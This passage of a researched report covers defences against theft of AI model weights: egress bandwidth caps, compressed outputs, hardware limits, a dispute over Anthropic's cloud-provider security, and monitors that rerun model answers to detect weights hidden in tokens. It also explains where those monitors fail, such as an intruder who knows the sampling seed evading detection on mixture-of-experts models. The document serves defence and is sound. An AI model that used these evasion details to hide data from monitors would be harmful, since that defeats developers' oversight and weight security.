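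Anthropic called its first limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy a model before Anthropic noticed. It also reported that setting even these first limits helped staff detect and respond to attacks, because they had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says only that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The company's next risk report, in August, still listed the limits among ten controls for protecting weights, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have an undisclosed weakness.

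Anthropic described the limits in May 2025 and February 2026 without giving a figure, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the number, which would help an intruder judge how fast they could copy data without attracting attention. Because the real figure isn't public, the arithmetic below uses invented limits.

### The minimum time for a theft

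The minimum time to copy a model through a capped connection is the number of bytes that must leave divided by the permitted rate. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB and its developer sends out 1 TB of text a day. If the developer caps outbound traffic at that rate, copying the weights takes at least one day.

These numbers are round but not absurd. Kimi K3 takes up 1.55 TB. Greenblatt cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generates 100 billion words a day. A terabyte holds about 500 billion tokens at two bytes each, which is nearly four times as much text.

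A fuller version of the formula includes the other things that affect the time:

minimum time = (S × c) / (L × n × u)

S is the size of the weights, and c is the fraction that remains after the thief compresses them. L is the daily limit at each data centre, n is the number of data centres from which the thief sends different parts of the model, and u is the share of each limit that the thief can use.

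| Case | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights, limit of 1 TB a day, thief uses all of it | 1 day |
| The same, but with 5 TB of weights | 5 days |
| The same as the first case, but with a limit of 100 GB a day | 10 days |
| Ten data centres with limits of 100 GB a day, thief in all ten | 1 day |
| The same as the first case, but the thief can use only 1% of the limit | 100 days |
| The same as the first case, but the thief compresses the weights to a sixteenth | 1.5 hours |
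| Ten data centres with limits of 100 GB a day, thief in one, 1% of the limit, weights compressed to a sixteenth | 62.5 days |

Spreading the traffic over ten data centres lets the developer set a tenth of the limit at each one. This helps only if an intruder can't easily get from one to another. Each data centre has a complete copy of the model, so someone with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in a day. If the same administrator account works at every data centre, the developer should assume that stealing the model would take a day.

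The biggest problem with this calculation is that an attacker could compress the weights. Even the low end of the range that Brown and colleagues reported, a factor of 16, would cut a one-day transfer to an hour and a half. A defender should therefore base the limit on the smallest usable copy of the model, as with any other volume threshold.

A thief who wants to avoid notice can use only part of the limit, which helps the defender. In the one-day case, the thief takes the entire connection and no customer gets an answer all day, which somebody would surely notice. Greenblatt argues that to avoid this, the thief would have to create large amounts of fake customer traffic or hide data in answers to real customers. Both would be hard to keep up for long, because fake traffic leaves traces and customers may notice strange answers. He doesn't estimate what share of the limit a thief could use,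 so the 1% in the table is only an illustration. Measuring that share for a real system requires testing how well the developer can detect data hidden in answers.

He also suggests that the developer make slow theft harder by regularly reordering the neurons in the model's layers. This doesn't change the model's answers as long as the connections between neurons change to match, but pieces copied on different days won't fit together. The thief then has to undo each reordering or copy more data.

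Whether any of these times is long enough depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds. Hugging Face cut off the agents that broke into its systems less than 58 hours after the first theft, which would be too slow for a one-day limit but fast enough for a ten-day one. xAI's 17 days in the Li case would be too slow for either.

The limit also has to apply to short periods. A steady 1 TB a day is about 12 MB per second. If a developer caps only the daily total at 1 TB, a thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could take the whole model in about 13 minutes.

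### Leaving room for customers

An egress limit has to be high enough for the developer's busiest periods, or customers will wait for answers or not get them. Because demand varies during the day, the limit has to be higher than the average traffic. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic, a developer that sends 1 TB a day needs a limit equivalent to at least 2 TB a day.

A thief could also use the extra room. Copying a 1 TB model at that rate would take half a day if the thief blocked all customer traffic. The thief could instead copy it in one day, without delaying any answers, by using only the 1 TB of daily capacity that customers leave idle. A fixed limit would not stop this. The developer would need to notice that total traffic had doubled or no longer matched the number of answers customers had received.

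Text is also the easiest output to accommodate under a bandwidth limit. A million 1 MB images add another terabyte, and a developer that offers image or video generation may send more data in that form than as text. It could run image and video models on separate servers, so that the servers holding the most valuable weights send only text. Software updates, error reports and routine administration also need some capacity, but this should be small compared with customer traffic.

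Greenblatt lists several ways to send less data out. The servers don't need to return a customer's question along with the answer. When a model writes several drafts and picks one, the others can stay inside, and so can most of its intermediate reasoning. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines in an adjoining data centre, which would have its own egress limit. The developer should still store the data it keeps inside, in case it needs to investigate later.

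### Compressing the answers

The developer can lower the limit much further by compressing the answers. A language model can compress text more than ordinary compression programs, which look for repeated strings, because it predicts which token is likely to come next. Arithmetic coding, the usual method, uses about −log2(p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. That is 0.15 bits for a token with a 90% probability and 6.6 bits for one with a 1% probability.

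The receiver needs the same model to decode the message, and it can't be the one the developer is trying to protect. Greenblatt therefore proposes using a weaker model that the developer could afford to lose:

1. An outer data centre receives a customer's question, gives it a number and passes it to an inner data centre.
2. The strong model, which exists only in the inner data centre, writes the answer.
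3. The inner data centre compresses the answer using the weak model's predictions and sends it out with the question's number.
4. The outer data centre decodes it with its own copy of the weak model and sends the full text to the customer.

The egress limit applies between the two data centres. The better the weak model predicts the strong one, the lower the limit can be, so the developer would train the weak model to imitate the strong one. Greenblatt hoped to need only about 0.1 bits per token. Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in a small experiment for the same proposal, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

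Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured several methods in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic. The table applies their results to the example of 1 TB of text a day and a 1 TB model, with the limit equal to the volume of compressed traffic.

| Method | Compressed size, as a fraction of the original | Limit per day | Minimum time for a theft |
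|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day |
| gzip, a common compression program | 0.77 | 770 GB | 1.3 days |
| Predictions from a general language model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days |
| Predictions from a model adapted to the topic | 0.10 | 100 GB | 10 days |
| Short rewrite of the answer, then compression | 0.034 to 0.039 | 34 to 39 GB | 26 to 29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 0.6 to 3.7 GB | 270 to 1,700 days |

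The methods were not all tested on the same text. The results for gzip and the two prediction methods come from real conversations with chatbots, the rewriting results from competition mathematics, and the last row from eight tests in mathematics, science and programming. gzip usually compresses text better than this, but here its input had already been converted into tokens.

The result for the adapted model is probably the most useful today, because the customer gets exactly the text the strong model wrote. Rinberg and colleagues trained ten small add-ons for a public seven-billion-parameter model, one for each group of conversations. Their software picked an add-on from the customer's question alone. It chose the right one only 55% of the time, but even a wrong one usually beat the unadapted model. The best possible choice of add-on would have reduced the text to 0.09 of its original size.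 At roughly 15 bits per uncompressed token, that is about 1.4 bits per token, 14 times the figure Greenblatt hoped for.

Short rewrites save more, but they change what the customer receives. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the most compressible of several answers barely affected accuracy. They didn't measure clarity or how well readers learned from the answers, and a customer who wants a thorough explanation may be unhappy with a terse one.

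The most extreme method, which resembles the game Twenty Questions, needs to send only ten bits out of the inner data centre. A small model, Claude Haiku, tries to solve a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The questions don't have to cross the boundary because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones.

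This worked on some problems but not most. Among problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, the method corrected between 23% and 72% on the easier tests and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. Much of the improvement came from making Haiku check its work. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't with a real customer. A developer could use this method for suitable questions and send the full compressed text for the rest, but those full responses would then determine the bandwidth limit.

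Compression also requires the developer to run a second model on every answer, on both sides of the boundary. The two copies must make identical predictions, and small differences in how chips round numbers can make their predictions differ. Once one token decodes wrongly, everything after it may be garbage.

Short messages create another problem, because each one needs an address and other overhead. Greenblatt imagines sending ten tokens at a time for each of 128 customers, which at 0.1 bits per token is 128 bits in total, but the standard internet headers on one packet are at least 320 bits. He suggests a purpose-built protocol with much shorter headers. Whatever the format, the limit has to count the headers as well as the content, since an intruder could hide data in either.

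The thief can also compress data. If the developer compresses its text to a tenth of its size and the thief compresses the weights to a sixteenth, the minimum time in the example is 15 hours. That is ten times longer than it would be without text compression, but shorter than the original day.

### Capping total output

A rate limit only delays a patient thief. More ambitiously, Greenblatt proposed capping the total amount of data that leaves during a model's lifetime. If that cap is smaller than the compressed weights, no complete copy can leave over the network, however long the thief waits.

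Greenblatt thought this might be possible because the number of tokens a top model writes might be close to its number of parameters. A well-known rule for training models efficiently calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A developer that expected to run a model on vastly more tokens than it had used for training would often do better to spend more on training a better model. Most of the tokens a model processes are also in the questions and documents customers send, rather than in its answers.

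In Greenblatt's example, GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10 TB. He guessed that the model would take up 100 TB, so a thief who used every outgoing bit would get only a tenth of it.

That guess now looks high for most models. Kimi K3 is 65 times smaller, and Anthropic called its weights "multi-terabyte" in February 2026. With a 5 TB model, the same books would be twice the size of the weights. A busy commercial service is further from the goal. In the earlier example, 1 TB of text a day comes to about 180 TB in six months, and compressing it to a tenth still leaves 18 times the size of the model. Greenblatt had expected the idea to work less well for heavily used models designed to be cheap to run.

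A total cap may still suit a model that serves only a developer's own researchers. It would also be useful for a model that a developer has trained but not released, because nobody outside the developer needs its answers yet.

### Software and hardware limits

A developer can enforce an egress limit in software, for example with a rule on a router or firewall. Anthropic describes its limits as "network-level restrictions" but doesn't specify how it enforces them. Software rules are easy to adjust, so the developer can give each service its own limit, raise it for a busy day, and block suspicious traffic automatically. But anyone who gains control of the router or firewall, or of an administrator's account, can also raise the limit.

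A hardware limit is set by the maximum speed of the network equipment. A network port that runs at 100 megabits per second can send at most 1.08 TB a day, whatever an intruder does to the servers behind it. To raise the limit, someone has to go to the data centre and replace the equipment. That takes more effort than changing a setting, both for an intruder and for staff with a legitimate need.

A non-profit task force is writing guidance for RAND's fifth security level, which concerns the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft, was published in March. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion, and calls for a hardware limit that holds "even if attempts go undetected".

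In this design, the weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of machines in a single building that can run only authorised, signed code. The enclave is part of a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Data can pass from the enclave to the rest of the network only through the hardware limit. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry under guard.

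This design largely avoids customer traffic because it has no public customers. It is meant mainly for a developer whose AI systems do most of its research internally. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers and summarising results inside the enclave, so that less data has to leave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and they require other controls where they aren't. Like Anthropic, they give no number for the limit. Each developer would set it according to the size of its model and the threats it expects.

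The limits mainly hinder training. When developers train one model across several sites, the sites regularly exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 2 TB, which would take two days to send at 1 TB a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make this kind of training infeasible, and suggest a speculative alternative in which sites exchange physical media daily. They leave open whether encrypted connections between sites could be safe enough to replace the physical media.

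The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029, and parts of it depend on chips that don't exist yet. The task force's team is now building mock versions of such data centres with leading AI developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

### What a cap does not cover

Small files leave too quickly for a cap to matter. At 1 TB a day, a 40 MB set of human ratings takes about three and a half seconds, and the K2 Team's smallest named dataset, at 159 GB, takes just under four hours. Larger datasets take longer, but even part of one is useful. Passwords, encryption keys and descriptions of training methods are smaller still. For these, a developer must rely on access controls, logs and alerts.

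Approved bulk transfers need an exception to the bandwidth limit. A developer that releases a new model through several cloud providers has to send each a full copy, and a limit low enough to stop a thief would also stop these deliveries. If staff can lift the limit for a delivery, an intruder may be able to use the same procedure. Two Anthropic controls that don't depend on bandwidth make an exception harder to misuse. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and it restricts where cloud storage systems can write them.

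A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive, and a drive that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes. Greenblatt suggests a building with one entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Part of his aim in limiting bandwidth was to leave attackers with physical theft, which is riskier than a remote attack and which far fewer people are in a position to try.

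An intruder who controls the servers can also misuse a model without stealing it, by running it there without the developer's monitoring and sending out only the answers. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. He guesses that a developer could make it hard for an intruder to do this for long undetected.

### The dispute over cloud providers

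A bandwidth cap on Anthropic's network can't protect copies of its models held elsewhere, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud services. In 2025 Anthropic required partners that host its models to have equivalent security. It gave nine examples, including audit logs, code review and protection against insiders. The list didn't include egress limits, but it wasn't meant to be complete.

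In late 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, an outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need. The policy required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it explicitly included corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

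The critic argued that Anthropic's written policy promised more than the company could deliver. Anthropic's weights run on machines in the cloud providers' data centres, and a senior executive at one of those providers could give an espionage team physical access to the machines. The critic argued that a competent team could then extract the weights, because most data centres lack the hardware protection needed to prevent it. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year, and didn't think Anthropic had been especially reckless.

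Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied its Level 3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. A colleague rejected the criticism for a different reason, pointing out that Anthropic had changed the policy in May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, to exclude "sophisticated insiders". He thought the term could cover people at partner companies as well as Anthropic's own staff.

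This reply led to a further argument about who counts as an insider. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". If that definition is read literally and applied to partners, it could exclude thousands of data centre workers from the threats Anthropic promised to protect against. The Anthropic employee explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He said data centre staff without that authorisation were still among the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. His impression was that the company was well protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

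Another participant defended the cloud providers. AWS designed its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that attackers with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand such attacks.

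The critic has the better reading of the policy. Anthropic's published text defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd term for people who work for Amazon or Google. Whether Anthropic actually fell short depends on how its partners protect the machines, and Anthropic has not published enough about this for outsiders to check.

After the dispute, Anthropic's next account of its security, in February 2026, contained no clearer definition. Anthropic still listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against and still excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined, as before, by their access to systems rather than to weights. It had also dropped the policy's fixed lists of required controls, which it called "overly rigid". By August, in the words of ai.rud.is, it was warning that its computing capacity was growing across providers "at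 uneven security maturity".

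## Checking model outputs for hidden data

An intruder on an inference server could hide pieces of the model's weights in answers that still read normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary customer account could collect them without changing the volume of traffic. An egress limit would slow this kind of theft but wouldn't necessarily reveal it, so the developer has to check the content of the answers to find hidden data.

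### Filters that read only the text

The simplest check uses a second, much smaller language model. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running all outgoing data through such a model and measuring its perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text surprising:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log2 p)

Here p is the probability that the small model gave to each token. If it gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Weights sent as text would look much like random tokens, and random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of at least 100,000 on average. The developer can block or flag any output with a perplexity above a chosen level.

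The filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. In Karvonen's example, if the developer let through 100 MB of flagged answers a day, a 2 TB model would take 20,000 days to leak out through them. Customers often ask for odd text, such as lists of random numbers, and most could still get it without an analyst's review because false alarms would just count against the daily allowance.

However, a text filter catches only crude attempts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) cites a cryptographic proof that hidden data can, in principle, have almost exactly the same statistics as genuine text. No efficient test of the text alone would then find it. But the developer, unlike an outside reader, can also run the model again.

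### Rerunning an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one partly at random. A common method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A computer generates the random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, prompt, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent at each position.

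Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a check:

1. A system outside the inference server logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the model version and settings.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs each prompt and its logged answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position.
4. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position. This is the prescribed token.
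5. It compares the prescribed token with the one the server sent. If they differ, it measures how far the sent token fell short.

In step 3, instead of writing a new answer, the verification server predicts each token from the text that the customer received, so one mismatch doesn't throw off later comparisons. Checking is also faster than writing because the model can process every position at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the same hardware can check three to ten times as many tokens as it can write.

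If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Customers normally receive answers before they are checked, so the check detects a leak only after it has happened. A developer could instead hold each answer until it passes the check, but customers would have to wait and the verification server would have to rerun every answer instead of a sample.

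### Small differences between machines

Honest servers don't always send the prescribed token, so a single mismatch isn't enough to show that something is wrong. Mismatches can occur because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right it gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. On AI hardware, the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and even how many other customers' requests the server is handling.

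*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no random choice and still produced 80 different answers. But in the paper's own tests, more than 98% of individual tokens matched the prescribed token exactly, and where one didn't, there were typically only two or three plausible candidates. Rounding errors are tiny, so they mostly change which token has the highest total when the top two are nearly tied. Rounding could easily swap totals of 12.31 and 12.30, but a swap between 12.31 and 9.80 needs another explanation.

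Outputs for the same prompt and seed may vary more on a commercial service than on a laboratory machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree that branched wherever two answers diverged. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment.

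Developers can remove much of this noise with software that always adds numbers in the same order. If they also use the same type of chip and the same settings for both runs, the verification server can simply test whether the tokens are equal. Karvonen and colleagues expect most real services to mix chips and software, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches, and an intruder could still hide data in them.

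### The bound on hidden data

To decide which mismatches to tolerate, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely it is that rounding noise could have produced the token:

score = ln Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

The gap is the shortfall from step 5, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a normal distribution. The prescribed token has a gap of zero and a score of ln(½), or about −0.69. Larger gaps give lower scores. Tokens that score above a threshold count as safe. The check labels the rest "suspicious" if they were among the model's top choices before the random numbers were added, and "dangerous" if they were not.

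The paper counts the tokens that the check would accept at each position and calculates the most information that any method could send through them, so it doesn't have to guess what an intruder would do. If the check would accept k tokens, the limit is log2(k) bits, which is zero when only the prescribed token is acceptable. If one position in 20 has two acceptable tokens and the others have one, the limit averages 0.05 bits per token. A free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits, so the limit is about 0.3% of the full capacity.

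Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of capacity, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. In the earlier example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day, the minimum time to steal the model would rise from one day to more than 200 days. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the check only slightly.

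The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10^−2, which is 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10^−2 per cent, which is 0.01%. The results plot the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is right and the abstract is evidently missing a per cent sign. If the developer in that example reran one answer in 1,000, it would check about 500 million tokens a day and get 50,000 false flags at 0.01%, or five million at 1%.

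The factor of 200 also overstates the benefit for a developer that already filters out gibberish. It assumes that without the check, an intruder could replace the text with anything, which a perplexity filter would catch. Data hidden in natural text can't exceed the randomness of the text, which is no more than about 1.4 bits per token according to the compression results in the previous section. The bound of 0.5% allows 0.08 bits per token, so rerunning answers would slow the theft for such a developer by a factor of perhaps 18. An intruder who first compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size would cut the 200 days to less than two weeks.

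However, the bound is a worst case that assumes the accomplice has the model's exact probabilities for every token. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much slower than the bound.

### What the developer has to trust

The check works only if the logged answers are the ones actually sent. If an intruder could log the model's genuine answer but send the customer a different one, the verification server would find nothing wrong. The same system therefore has to both log the answers and send them, and it should keep the log in an append-only store. It should also refuse to send anything that doesn't match an incoming request.

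The verification server must also be uncompromised, but it holds another copy of the weights, which makes it a target too. It is easier to protect than an inference server because it doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out only the result of each check. A developer can give it very little outgoing bandwidth, or keep it offline most of the time. The developer must also keep secret which answers will be rerun, since an intruder who knew could hide data only in the others.

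The seeds are harder to secure. An intruder who can choose or influence them could send data in answers that pass the check. The paper's threat model lets outside attackers pick the seeds, but its appendix assumes that they can't. A developer should follow the appendix by not letting customers set seeds and by limiting how often a server can restart an answer. Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter bounds for a system in which a trusted machine releases the random numbers one token at a time, but the inference server would have to contact that machine throughout every answer.

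Some services also speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft several tokens ahead. In some versions, the large model accepts any draft token that is likely enough, even if it would have generated a different one. The check must then allow more tokens, which leaves more room for hidden data. The paper's main tests didn't include this technique.

Checking outputs does not stop an intruder from signalling through the timing of messages, stealing a backup or using a developer's account. Rinberg and colleagues leave all of these to other defences.

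A mismatch can also come from an ordinary fault. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Their version of the check could identify a model running at four-bit precision almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Catching such faults gives developers a reason to rerun answers even if nobody ever tries to steal the weights. Most genuine alarms will probably come from bugs, since bugs are far more common than thefts.

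### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder may leave little evidence in any one answer, so the developer has to combine evidence from many. Repeating a test on each answer doesn't work because false alarms add up. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each answer, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 harmless answers is 92%. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to work out how to combine the evidence, partly because nobody knows in advance whether an intruder would hide data in one customer's answers, one machine's, or a few tokens of everyone's.

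*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) offers a solution: a sequential test that a developer can update after every answer for as long as it likes. Keri Warr of Anthropic also co-wrote the two 2025 papers on rerunning answers.

The test checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the prescribed token led the runner-up by at least a certain margin. The margin is necessary because between 41% and 87% of harmless answers in the paper contained at least one mismatch. Mismatches at wide margins are much rarer on an honest server.

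Before monitoring starts, the developer measures how often harmless answers contain such a wide mismatch, and calculates a cautious upper bound on the rate, q. The evidence starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor updates it:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a wide mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The value of λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, and it depends only on earlier answers:

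λ = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)), but never below 0 or above 0.5/q

r = (S + ½) / j

In this formula, j is the index of the current answer, S is the number of earlier answers that contained a wide mismatch, and r is the resulting estimate of the server's current rate. Suppose q is 10% and five of the next seven answers contain a wide mismatch.

| Answer | Wide mismatch | λ | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
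| 1 | Yes | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | No | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 4.4 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.0 | 5.5 | 69 |
| 5 | No | 5.0 | 0.5 | 34 |
| 6 | Yes | 5.0 | 5.5 | 189 |
| 7 | Yes | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1,040 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200, which would happen after the seventh answer. If the first four answers had contained no wide mismatches, the evidence would have fallen to 0.42. By then r would be down to 10%, λ would be zero, and the evidence would stay there until wide mismatches became more common than expected.

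The level of 200 comes from the mathematics of gambling. Suppose an honest server produces wide mismatches in exactly 10% of answers. When λ is 5, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with one dollar, never borrows and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, however long the game lasts. An honest server therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever triggering the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that the developer set q too low, for a total of 1% over the monitor's lifetime.

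The full method runs seven of these calculations side by side, each with a different margin, and averages them, so the developer doesn't have to guess which margin will expose an intruder. If the other six contributed nothing, the calculation in the example would need to reach 1,400, which would take one more wide mismatch.

The 1% chance of a false alarm applies to each monitor, so a developer that ran one for each of 1,000 servers could get up to ten false alarms. If the servers shared a single calibration, an alarm level of 200,000 would bring the chance of any false alarm back to 1%. In the example, it would take only four or five more wide mismatches to reach that level.

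### Results for four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and used half for calibration and half for testing. They simulated one intruder who didn't know the seed, and so couldn't tell which token the verification server would expect, and another who knew the seed and could keep to changes that resembled rounding noise. For each test, they made 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 test answers.

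| Model | Harmless answers with any mismatch | Without the seed: median answers before the alarm | With the seed: streams with an alarm at the lowest, middle and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

In every stream, the monitor caught the intruder that lacked the seed, and it never raised an alarm on harmless answers. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 independent streams, because each model's streams all reuse the same 250 answers. The 1% guarantee is based on the mathematics, not on this result.

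Results for the intruder with the seed varied widely. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor raised no alarm at any of the three rates. Honest copies of that model already produce many mismatches at wide margins, so the intruder's changes added little. OLMoE-1B-7B has the same problem. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and a tiny rounding difference may change which part they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from other differences. The hypothesis deserves a larger test because many large models share the design.

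The seed may not stay secret. Keeping it from an intruder on the inference server requires a separate, protected system for choosing tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues included the second intruder because that protection might fail.

The three-class check from 2025, set to raise an alarm at the first token it flagged as dangerous, went off in at least 98% of harmless streams. This is expected even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The harmless test answers from Llama-3.2-3B contained about 52,000 tokens, so that rate would produce about five false flags, and a single flag triggers the alarm.

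In every stream, the same alarm missed the intruder who did not have the seed. That intruder's tokens were unlikely under the seed but still among the model's top choices, so the check rated them suspicious instead of dangerous. This comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who never recommended raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. But a developer who took that obvious shortcut would have gotten false alarms from honest servers and missed a compromised one.

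### Keeping the calibration current

The 1% guarantee holds only while honest answers behave as they did during calibration. A new chip, a software update, a new model or a change in what customers ask can all raise the rate of harmless mismatches. The developer may then have to recalibrate, which would be a regular job for a service that changes its software every week. The developer also has to calibrate while the server is known to be clean. If an intruder were already altering answers, the monitor would treat the alterations as normal.

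The researchers ran one request at a time in their tests. A busy server handles many together, which Rinberg and colleagues call the most common source of numerical noise. A commercial service would therefore probably have more harmless mismatches, which would make the monitor less sensitive.

A larger calibration set could recover some of that sensitivity. The test used 125 answers per model to set q. Even if none of them contains a wide mismatch, the paper's formula gives

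(1 − q)^125 = 0.005 / 7

and therefore a q of 5.6%. An intruder who causes wide mismatches in 3% of answers would stay below it. With 1,250 clean answers q would fall to 0.6%, and a commercial service can easily produce that many. This would help less on a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, where wide mismatches really are common.

### Slow leaks and small secrets

Stealing a model through the leaks that the monitor missed would be slow. The highest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an intruder who used every answer from a service that sends out 500 billion tokens a day would need about 530 days to steal a 1 TB model. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size would reduce this to about 33 days, which would still give the developer time to find the intruder in some other way.

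An encryption key is much smaller. At the same rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in the test. If the developer reran one answer in 1,000, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including any of those 30. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining leaks could expose small secrets.

The developer can make the accomplice's job harder by returning only the text. In both simulated attacks, the accomplice relied on token probabilities, which some services return with each answer. According to the paper, Anthropic's main interface doesn't offer them, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding them blocks the methods tested but not every possible method.

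Some small secrets can be worth as much as the model. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to open it. A developer should therefore keep its backup keys off the inference servers, so that an intruder there has no key to send out.
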